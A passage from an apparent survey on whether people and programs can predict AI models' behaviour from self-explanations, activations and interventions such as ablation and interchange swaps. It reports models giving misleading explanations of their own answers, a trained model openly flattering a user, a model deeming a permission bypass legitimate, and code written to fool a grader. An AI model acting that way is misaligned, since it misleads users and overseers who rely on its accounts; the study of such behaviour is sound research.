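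Knowing a model well can still help people find its mistakes if they look for them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and noticing how much it would overvalue bathrooms. Their participants had the same formula but were busy with other questions. The criterion is about what people can infer, but a test of their decisions also depends on whether they think to make the inference.

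The results on confidence support leaving the feeling of understanding out of the criterion. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) likewise treats the ability to predict an AI's decisions as a minimal requirement for understanding, and records people's impressions of the explanations separately. It uses artificial patterns in time series that nobody could recognise from experience, so that prior knowledge doesn't help. It then asks people to describe the rule as well.

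Prior knowledge is a harder problem for the criterion than poor decisions. A loan officer who understands borrowers can predict a good lending model's decisions without seeing its formula. Only a test that includes enough of the model's mistakes, like the one Hase and Bansal used, will distinguish her from a colleague who knows the formula.

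## Predicting language models from their own explanations and their activations

A language model will give a fluent explanation of its answer when asked, but the explanation may not describe what caused the answer, because the model generates it the same way as any other text. Researchers have therefore tested whether these explanations help people and programs predict the model's other answers. They have also tested whether looking at the model's activations helps.

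### Explanations that models write themselves

Chen and colleagues published the first test of this kind for free-form explanations in 2023, with discouraging results. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, and explained their answers. People then used the explanations to predict how each model would answer related questions. About 77% of these predictions were right for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

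Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between explanations in which the model reasoned step by step before answering and those in which it justified an answer it had already given, though they had expected the step-by-step explanations to do better. They also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), although different people's ratings agreed moderately well (0.39). Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations better guides to behaviour.

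The 2023 study did not measure how well people would have predicted the answers without an explanation. Later studies included such a baseline and found that explanations improved prediction. In 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In most tasks, the model used a short description to predict something, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. In one task, it chose whom a car should hit in a set of moral dilemmas. Five other language models predicted the tested models' answers, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases.

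Explanations from all 18 models raised the predictors' average accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain, which is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed, ranged from 11% to 37% across models. Across tasks, it ranged from 6% for the moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Explanations from larger Qwen 3 models helped the predictors more than those from smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

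Some explanations were badly misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which would now kill the men. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

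In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but no more common when they differed in race, sex or age. This pattern does not suggest that the models were hiding their use of race or sex. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant features. They add that their tests gave models no clear reason to misreport, so the results may not carry over to a model that has one.

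Hong and Roth used the same type of question as Chen and colleagues, and also found that explanations produced large gains for language models acting as predictors. Part of the gain came from predictors' tendency to assume that a model would repeat its original answer. Explanations reduced this tendency, especially when the original answer was wrong. Human participants gained much less.

The participants' written reasons suggest why. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion that they could apply directly to the new question. Often it didn't, and sometimes it misled them. One person read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. The language models' predictions on these questions agreed with people's only about 60% of the time, so an explanation that helps a language model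 may not help a person much.

### What kind of explanation helps most

One can also explain a model's answer by changing parts of the input, measuring which of them affect the output most, and reporting the result in a sentence. In a later study, Hong and Roth compared this approach with models' own explanations on 1,204 pairs of questions about passages from Wikipedia. Given a small model's answer to one question, GPT-5 mini predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of predictions that matched exactly.

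| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| The model's justification after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

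Quoting a whole sentence helped far more than naming a word, which usually means little without its context. Rewording the evidence to make it more fluent removed most of the benefit. As with the plausibility ratings in 2023, how well an explanation reads is a poor indicator of how useful it is.

Step-by-step reasoning did much better here than a justification written afterwards, although the two had performed about equally in both earlier studies that compared them. The passages probably account for much of this difference. In one case, the predictor expected the model to give a founding date for the "Office of Eastern Medicine". The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and the predictor then correctly expected no answer. Any careful reader of the passage could have supplied that fact. Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to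 predict other models and confirmed that much of the benefit came from information of this kind. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24 points and predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.

### Models that misjudge their own decision boundaries

Saying which factors matter is easier than saying exactly where a decision would change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do the harder task. A decision boundary separates the inputs that get one answer from those that get the other. For the lender's applicants with one missed payment, the boundary is at an income of 37.5.

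Seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 from their age and education. They made similar judgments about house prices and heart disease. Each dataset contained every combination of a few features, fewer than 2,000 in all, so the researchers could record a model's answer to every case and find exactly where its answers changed. The researchers then asked the model to alter each case so that it would give the opposite answer, and checked its answer to the altered case in a new conversation.

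The models nearly always found changes that reversed their answers, but the changes were often enormous. When o3 had to alter a house so that it would value the house at more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. This is like telling the lender's refused applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of 200.

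When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often changed too little. On the income task, 36% of their changes reversed the answer, down from 97% without the instruction. An applicant who relied on a change that was too small might raise her income to 33 and be refused again. Across all tasks, the models found a smallest possible change in 15% of cases on average, up from 3% without the instruction, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

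The models more likely failed because they did not try to predict their own answers than because they couldn't measure the size of a change. In a separate test, o3 always picked out the closest of four cases. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of one model's reasoning and found no explicit attempt to work out what the model itself would answer. The model often wrote as if the boundary belonged to some other model that it couldn't consult. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

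All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. The result does not conflict with the gains the same research group reported in 2026. A loan officer who says only that income helps and missed payments hurt can improve a colleague's predictions about many applicants, even if the officer doesn't know where the cut-off is. The 2026 test also grouped ages and other numbers into broad bands, so predictors rarely needed an exact threshold.

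### Finding the causes of unexpected behaviour

All these studies chose the questions and the possible changes in advance. In ordinary use, a model may do something odd for a reason that nobody has thought of. For *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, Adam Karvonen and three colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) that looks for such behaviour and tests what causes it. It has four steps:

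1. Run the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second language model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have the second model run 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs in new responses.
4. Have a language model acting as judge review the experiments and score how well they support the proposed cause.

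One of the prompts contained a short function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named "max" and "min". It multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Google's Gemma 3 27B said it returns 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the two numbers "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, only one of 30 responses was wrong.

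Other edits narrowed down the cause. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma was wrong about 57% of the time. Removing all the surrounding code made no real difference. When a comment was added to explain what the two numbers do, Gemma was still wrong 73% of the time. It apparently relied on what the names suggest, even though it often traced each step of the arithmetic correctly before it gave its summary.

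CHIVE also found cases where a model's stated reasoning pointed to the wrong cause. A prompt asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list. When CHIVE moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only four of 30 responses.

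Karvonen and colleagues relied on CHIVE's measured results rather than its written explanations, because a language model had written the explanations and many were probably incomplete. From each investigation, they took up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points, and marked each claim true or false using their cut-offs of 50 and 15 points. The false claims were hard to spot because each was about a possible cause that the investigating model had chosen to test.

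### Reading activations

With these claims, Karvonen and colleagues could test whether looking inside a model helps anyone predict it. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and gave the probability that a claim about it was true. In some runs, it could also consult a tool up to five times. There were three tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations.
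- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen word or part of a word.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short label.

None of them helped. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, along with results from repeating the test with two other predictors. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

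| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. The tools also did not help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, and more tool calls made no difference. The researchers had another Claude model spend a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool, without success. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to hope for this result.

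The predictors did take the tools' output into account. In one conversation, Gemma called a program with "xqc", a famous streamer on the video site Twitch, although the user had named no streamer. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated program elsewhere in the prompt. From the conversation alone, Opus gave a 56% probability that changing this default would matter, and it did. After seeing the natural-language autoencoder's description of Gemma as listing famous streamers, Opus lowered its estimate to 32%.

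In another case, the tool helped. Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to stop the computer from optimising the program. Opus first attributed this mistake to the surrounding text. But the tool's descriptions kept repeating the same phrase about optimisation, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the association, and Opus correctly revised its answer. Over the whole test, such successes and failures roughly cancelled out.

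Karvonen and colleagues examined why the descriptions helped so little. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that the edit would change, but a reader could already see both in the conversation. The predictor needed to know whether the feature caused the behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated this causal link for only three of 479 true claims. They also tended to make Opus predict that edits would have no effect, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%.

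The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests, in which researchers fine-tuned a model to hide something and asked others to find it. In one test, a model had learned to keep a word secret. Investigators could find the word by looking for a concept that was active inside the model but appeared nowhere in the conversation. This doesn't work for a mistake like Gemma's, because the cause appears in the prompt, along with many other features.

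Karvonen and colleagues examined whether the tools are useful for suggesting causes, which researchers can then test in other ways. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked each for its five best guesses at the cause. For every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the test suggests that thinking of the right cause is often easier than telling it apart from the wrong ones.

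The tools may be more useful than they appeared in these tests. In a blog post accompanying *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers note that most of the behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation inside the model. The predictors could only read activations, and methods that change them or analyse the weights might do better. The best possible score is also unknown, because it may be impossible to predict the effects of some changes without trying them.

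The test is also somewhat artificial, since anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt. But Anthropic uses such tools in its published assessments of new models, where there is often no clean experiment to run. An assessment might report, for example, that a model saw bypassing a permission as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it seen doing so as illegitimate, which the report doesn't establish. The researchers still think the tools are valuable for revealing internal states, but they recommend treating causal claims based on them as no more than suggestive. That caution seems fair, since the tools' failure on questions people can check gives little reason to trust them on questions nobody can check.

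### Training models to predict and explain themselves

Ordinary training does not reward a model for predicting how it would behave in another conversation, so it may never have learned to. Hase and Potts tried to teach models to reveal what influences them. In their method, a model reasons through and answers a question that contains a cue, such as the user's opinion. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state that the cue influenced it, trying up to ten times until the prediction is right. Training then makes the rewritten reasoning more likely and the original less likely.

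This worked very well for cues. On one set of logic problems, the share of influenced answers that the second model detected rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. The method makes a model disclose its flattery but doesn't stop the flattery. In one example, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat a donut her husband had been saving, and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her and did not mention her opinion as a reason. After training, it reasoned that most people would disapprove, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and agreed with her anyway.

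The skill carried over to cues that were not in the training data, but not much further. The model still mostly did not mention cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Training on more general changes to the questions improved predictions by only about two percentage points, and on two of the four datasets this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning. Training on cues did not help with general changes, or vice versa.

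One can also train a model to answer what-if questions about itself directly, instead of improving the reasoning. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, the source of the capital-cities experiment, trained models to predict whether their answers would change if a planted cue were removed, as did Guo and colleagues in 2026. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on CHIVE's much more varied claims, using about 37,000 for one and 40,000 for the other. They then tested both models on planted cues, which were not a target of the training. Half the cues had changed the model's answer. The table shows how often each predictor predicted that a cue had made a difference.

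| Predictor | User's opinion: real effects caught | User's opinion: false alarms | Exam cue: real effects caught | Exam cue: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
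| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the smaller model's explanations described practically every cue as having mattered, and the larger model's described hardly any that way. Both improved with training, though the larger model still missed most of the real effects. Training also helped on new CHIVE claims, including claims about conversations from a different source, in which an automated tester puts the model in difficult situations. This generalisation is much broader than any reported before. But on these claims the trained models only matched Opus, which had no special training and only read the conversations.

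Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words. The larger model's accuracy at saying when a planted cue had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On CHIVE's claims, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they often described specific effects that were wrong. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference to either. These results are less encouraging than those of Mayne and colleagues, possibly because a model can more easily describe how it weighs a patient's age and blood pressure than explain an unusual mistake in a long conversation.

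Training a model to predict itself may also change the behaviour it is learning to predict. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty that kept the smaller model's ordinary responses almost the same. The penalty did not improve the model's predictions, but a developer could use it to add self-prediction to a finished model with little change to how it responds to users.

### Privileged self-knowledge

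A model might predict its own behaviour well because it has information that no outsider has, or because it has learned about that behaviour the way an outsider would. The counterfactual criterion credits both equally, but the difference matters because asking a model with privileged self-knowledge could reveal things that watching it would not.

Binder and colleagues introduced the standard test in 2024. Researchers train two models on the same records of how one of them behaves. If that model then predicts its own behaviour better than the other model, it probably has access to information that the records don't contain. Binder and colleagues found this advantage when models predicted their own output for a given input, but not when the models were asked about planted cues. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found the advantage for planted cues, using Qwen3-8B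 and Llama 3.1 8B.

Karvonen and colleagues used the same two models with CHIVE's claims and found that neither had an advantage in predicting itself. They trained each model on 23,944 claims about itself and the same number about the other model, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. They are unsure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or both models may first have to learn the general habits of the model they are predicting. That takes little data for planted cues and much more for varied conversations, so an advantage might appear only with further training.

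Mayne and colleagues found contrary evidence. When they replaced models' own explanations with those from other models, the normalised gain fell in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Some models may have benefited from seeing their own earlier reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also showed a 1.7-point advantage for their own explanations.

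This need not mean that the models can look inside themselves. A model that gives a lot of weight to age in judging patients may also tend to mention age in its explanations, whether or not it can access what drove its answer. A different model can reach the same answer by giving more weight to blood pressure, and its explanation will then be less helpful for predicting the first model. The substitute models in this test had also learned nothing about the model they replaced, whereas the outsiders in the CHIVE test had studied thousands of examples of the target model's behaviour. A few hundred examples might have closed the four-point gap, but Mayne and colleagues did not test this.

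## Predicting the effect of removing or replacing a model's internal parts

The tools that gave predictors no help on CHIVE's claims only read activations, but researchers who study mechanisms usually also change them. Anyone who claims to know what an internal part does should be able to predict what will happen when that part changes. For example, someone might claim that a unit in a lending network holds the number of missed payments. That claim is wrong if overwriting the unit with its value from another applicant's run doesn't give the first applicant the second one's penalty.

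Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a fact off the activations, but the network may not use that fact, just as the lender's model does not use the red stamps. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters spelling a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

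Ablation, or switching off part of a model, tests whether the model uses that part. Early experimenters switched off units at random and found that performance declined gradually, much as it does in damaged brains. Later experimenters switched off particular units to find out what each contributed. The results can be hard to interpret because a network often spreads one concept over many units and uses one unit for several concepts, so switching off a unit disturbs several concepts at once. Replacing a unit's value with a meaningful one, as in the capital-cities experiment, allows much more specific predictions.

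### Swapping values between runs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three single-digit numbers, a, b and c. Its answers alone can't reveal the order in which it adds them. One hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c, and that a particular group of units holds a + b. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on the base input 1, 2, 3. It outputs 6.
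2. Run it on the other input, 4, 5, 6, and record the activations of the units. According to the hypothesis, they stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run the network on 1, 2, 3 again, but overwrite the units with the recorded activations.
4. Compare the output with the prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

An interchange intervention runs a model on one input while replacing some units' activations with their values from another input. Suppose a model computes a + b + c, and we run it on 1, 2, 3 with some units' activations taken from its run on 4, 5, 6. An output of 6 would mean that the units made no difference, and 15 would suggest that they hold the whole sum. An output of 12 would be consistent with the units holding a + b (9 + 3), b + c (1 + 11) or a + c (2 + 10). These three hypotheses give the same prediction because each number in the second input is three larger than its counterpart in the first.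 With 4, 6, 9 as the second input, the predicted output would be 13 for a + b, 16 for b + c and 15 for a + c.

One swap is therefore not enough. The 1,000 possible inputs can be paired in a million ways. If every swap gives the predicted output, and so does every swap of the units said to hold c, the two-step sum is a causal abstraction of the network. A causal abstraction is a simpler causal model whose variables correspond to groups of units, so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing its units. The network may have far more connections than the simple model, as long as the extra ones don't change these effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the idea into a general theory.

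Few hypotheses about real networks pass every test, so researchers report a score:

interchange intervention accuracy = (number of swaps with the predicted output) / (number of swaps)

A network can have a low score and still answer every ordinary question correctly. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes one that takes two true-or-false inputs and is right on all four combinations. The proposed causal model has two internal variables, and each can be tested with 16 ordered pairs of inputs. Six of the 32 swaps give a different output from the one the causal model predicts, so the score is 26/32, or 81.25%. Training the network to match the causal model raised the score to 100% without changing any ordinary answers, so the two versions can't be told apart by those answers alone.

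Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, in pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the pairs right, and swaps showed that it partly followed the logical steps the researchers had used to label them. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no sign of following those steps.

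*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studied the adder again, using a real language model, GPT-2 Small, and numbers from 1 to 10. The hypotheses that the model first adds a and b, b and c, or a and c all had intermediate accuracy from layer 5 to layer 11. According to the paper, this suggests that the model passes gradually from separate numbers to a total. By the counterfactual criterion, a researcher who believes any one of these hypotheses partly understands the model. To understand it better, the researcher would have to know which hypothesis applies to which inputs.

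### Causal scrubbing and the explanation that everything matters

Causal scrubbing tests whether a model's output stays the same when it should, whereas an interchange intervention usually tests whether the output changes in the right way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes how researchers replace activations with those from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then check whether the model behaves as before. If the adder's units hold only a + b, researchers can run the adder on 1, 2, 3 and overwrite those units' activations with the ones from 0, 3, 8. The output should still be 6, since 0 + 3 = 1 + 2. If the hypothesis treats a part as irrelevant, replacing its activations with those from any input should leave the model's behavior unchanged.

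Hubinger's main objection to causal scrubbing, in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, was that it would pass the trivial explanation that the entire model is relevant to every behaviour. Under that explanation, no two different inputs are equivalent, so the researchers have nothing to replace and the behaviour does not change. He concluded that causal scrubbing shows that an explanation is sufficient, but not that everything in it is necessary.

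Adding an ablation test does not rule out the trivial explanation that the circuit is the whole network. By the review's definition, a circuit (a set of parts and the connections between them) is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour worse, and removing the whole network certainly does that. Ruling out the trivial explanation also requires testing whether a smaller circuit would be enough.

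A commenter replied that Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, was experimenting with a way to do this. Its method penalised larger explanations, measured by how many dimensions of the model's internal signal they claimed the model used. It also required that an adversary could not change the output much by restoring parts the explanation had called unimportant. The commenter did not claim that this answered every concern. One difficulty is setting the penalty. If it is too small, explanations can include unnecessary parts, and if it is too large, they may leave out parts that matter only occasionally. The review warns that parts outside the main circuit may handle edge cases, which safety tests are often meant to examine.

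The counterfactual criterion rules out the trivial explanation more directly, because someone who knows only that every part of the adder matters can't predict that the swap will give 12.

### Predicting the effect of switching off many parts

Both methods need a hypothesis about the mechanism. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, did without one. They wanted to predict how a model's output on a given input would change if someone switched off any set of its parts, and called this component modelling. Their predictor is a sum:

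predicted output = b + (sum of the scores w of all the parts left on)

The constant b and the scores are fitted separately for each input. For an image classifier with 2,306 filters, which are small pattern detectors, the procedure for one image was as follows:

1. Switch off a random 10% of the filters by setting their weights to zero, and record the output.
2. Do this 50,000 times with different random sets.
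3. Use linear regression to find the scores that best fit the recorded outputs.
4. Switch off new random sets, and compare the outputs with the formula's predictions.

The output here was the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so it was positive when the classifier was right. Shah and colleagues did the same for two larger classifiers, with 22,720 and 82,944 parts, switching off 5% of the parts at a time.

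The predictions correlated strongly with the measured outputs on the new sets. For all three classifiers, the method did better than four alternatives, whatever share of the parts was switched off. One alternative was to switch off each part alone and add up the effects. The method's success was surprising because parts of a deep network interact in complicated ways, so there was no obvious reason why a sum should describe them. Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose lasting edits to the models.

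The formula has only 2,307 numbers but covers more than 10³⁰⁰ possible sets of filters. Correlation measures only how well the predictions rise and fall with the real outputs, so a formula could score perfectly even if every change it predicted was twice as large as the real one. Someone who has the scores for one photograph can also answer a vast number of questions about it without knowing what any filter detects or what would happen with another photograph.

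### Common tests since 2025

Until recently, researchers mostly judged each new method with their own tasks and measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark. One of its tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The others involve arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science. The tests use four existing language models, with 117 million to 8 billion weights.

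Half of the benchmark concerns circuits. A method ranks a model's parts or connections by importance. The testers keep the top-ranked ones and overwrite everything else with activations from a counterfactual input. They then calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer over the answer that would be right for the counterfactual input. N is the full network, C is the network with only the circuit left intact, and ∅ is the network with everything overwritten. If these preferences are 4, 2 and −4, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. The testers repeat this for circuits of many sizes, starting with 0.1% of the network, so a method can't succeed by declaring that everything matters. One of the two overall measures is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, which is zero for a perfect method.

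The other half tests how well methods find where a model holds a particular variable, using interchange interventions to check the results. Distributed alignment search, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), did best. It learns which combinations of units to swap, rather than swapping whole units. It trains on the same kind of intervention that the benchmark uses, which probably helps. The features that sparse autoencoders extract did no better than the model's own neurons.

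*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports further progress from a competition. One team combined the rankings from several methods. Another left out connections that seemed to help the model on some samples of a task and hurt it on others. The second team's method was among the best in most tests, with distances of 0.01 to 0.08. But for one model on the multiple-choice questions, its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for an older, simpler method.

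### What to put in place of the removed part

The effect of ablating part of a model depends on what value replaces the original. The lender's refused applicant has a missed-payment term of −0.5. Replacing it with 0 raises her score to 0.2, and she gets the loan. Replacing it with the average applicant's value, −0.25, raises her score only to −0.05, and the lender still refuses. Replacing it with the value from someone with three missed payments lowers her score to −1.3.

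Setting a value in a network to zero may also produce a combination of activations that no real input would cause. Shah and colleagues therefore stress that ablation does not simply remove a part, and they present their scores as predictions of the effect of a particular kind of ablation. Mueller and colleagues use values from counterfactual inputs because the part would take those values in a real run. The choice of counterfactual input then largely determines what the test measures. If the counterfactual sentence replaces Mary with a random name, the test measures the model's preference for Mary over that name, and may miss whatever the model uses to choose between Mary and John.

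The shared task's results show how much the choice of replacement values matters. A standard method estimates each connection's importance from the effect of replacing the value it carries. The table compares the method's distance from perfect faithfulness using average values with its distance using values from a counterfactual input. Lower is better, and the final test always used counterfactual values.

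| Model and task | Random ranking | Average values | Counterfactual values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2, names | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5, names | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1, arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1, hard science questions | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Counterfactual values did better in every row, but this may be partly because the search then matched the test. The benchmark also includes a network that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check the rankings against it. On that network, average values did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73.

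Asiaee (2026) argues in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that anyone reporting such a score should state which inputs and interventions it averages over. The same hypothesis may score very well when testers swap each of its variables with 10% probability and poorly when they swap each with 50% probability. The two scores measure different things, so neither is a more accurate estimate of the other.

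Asiaee also accounts for chance in the test results. With the simplest method in the paper, estimating an average to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 tests, and getting within one point takes about 18,400. These figures assume that the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. In practice, people often look at the results after a few hundred tests and decide whether to continue, which makes it easy to stop when the results happen to look good. Asiaee's confidence intervals stay valid no matter how often someone checks, and a refined version needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the paper's experiments. When applied to circuits in GPT-2 Small, the method showed that some apparent differences between techniques could have been due to chance. However, a certified accuracy of 99% is an average, so a rare kind of swap could still fail every time.

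### Parts that work together

Suppose a network version of the lender's model has two units that both detect a missed payment, and the network subtracts 0.5 from the score if either is active. Switching off just one unit leaves the refused applicant's score at −0.3, so someone who tests the units one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Switching off both raises the score to 0.2, and the lender approves the application.

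A sum of scores can't describe this exactly. When Shah and colleagues' formula is fitted equally to all four combinations, it gives each unit a score of −0.25. It gets every lending decision right, although each predicted output is wrong by 0.125. But if each unit is off in only 10% of the runs, both are off in about one run in a hundred. The fitted scores shrink to −0.05, and the formula wrongly predicts a refusal when both units are off. A predictor can therefore be accurate on average and still miss a backup mechanism.

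A network with 2,306 parts has more than 2.6 million pairs of parts to test. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) studied whether a system can learn from testing a few pairs to predict the effects of changing the others. The system switches off or replaces its own parts, records what happens, and fits a predictor to the results. Tomaszewski built the test networks so that some parts were critical, some had backups, and some mattered mainly in combination, but did not give the system this information.

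As the system went from having tried 4 pairs to 56, its average error on untried interventions fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148, and the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the effects rose from 0.63 to 0.88. The system found backups well but did not reliably find parts that mattered mainly in combination. When it used its predictions to decide how to reorganise the network, it did not do significantly better than a simpler policy that relied directly on the recorded results. In a larger image classifier, the approach was no better than putting the same effort into trying out repairs.

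The predictor learns from a record of which parts changed and what followed. An outsider with the same record could presumably fit the same predictor, so what Tomaszewski calls self-knowledge does not seem to be privileged.

### Large weights that do little

People often can't read the effects of removing a part directly from a model's weights. Nicholas Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, show why this is so even in a language model with one layer and 2.9 million weights. They rewrote the model as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions in the text, internal features and outputs. These connections share a channel that carries only 256 numbers, so training can't set each of them separately, and making one connection useful can make an unrelated one large by accident.

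For example, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". Of all the direct connections from the last token, "IN", to possible next tokens, the largest favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection affects the model's predictions about a thousand times less than the most effective connections from "IN", because other parts of the model outweigh it. Someone who read the weights would wrongly expect it to matter most. The little effect it has makes the predictions worse. Turner, Wu and Batson call such irrelevant or harmful connections interference weights. Anthropic researchers had earlier worked out the idea in a toy model.

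Large connections can also cancel each other out. For example, one internal feature is active at line breaks in computer code, and its largest positive incoming connections come from positions in the text. Position also affects the feature by a second route, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant amount, so the feature depends little on position despite those large connections. Overwriting only one of the contributions would have an effect that does not reflect what position normally does.

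Turner, Wu and Batson therefore ranked connections by their estimated effect on the model's output instead of by size. Removing the 70% with the smallest estimated effects raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01, compared with a total of about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is about 50 million connections, roughly 17 times the number of weights in the original model. They think describing the model in different units is a more promising way to simplify it than improving the ranking. Their most direct measure, the change in error when a connection is removed, took too much computation to calculate for every connection, even in this tiny model.

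### Prospects for a complete account

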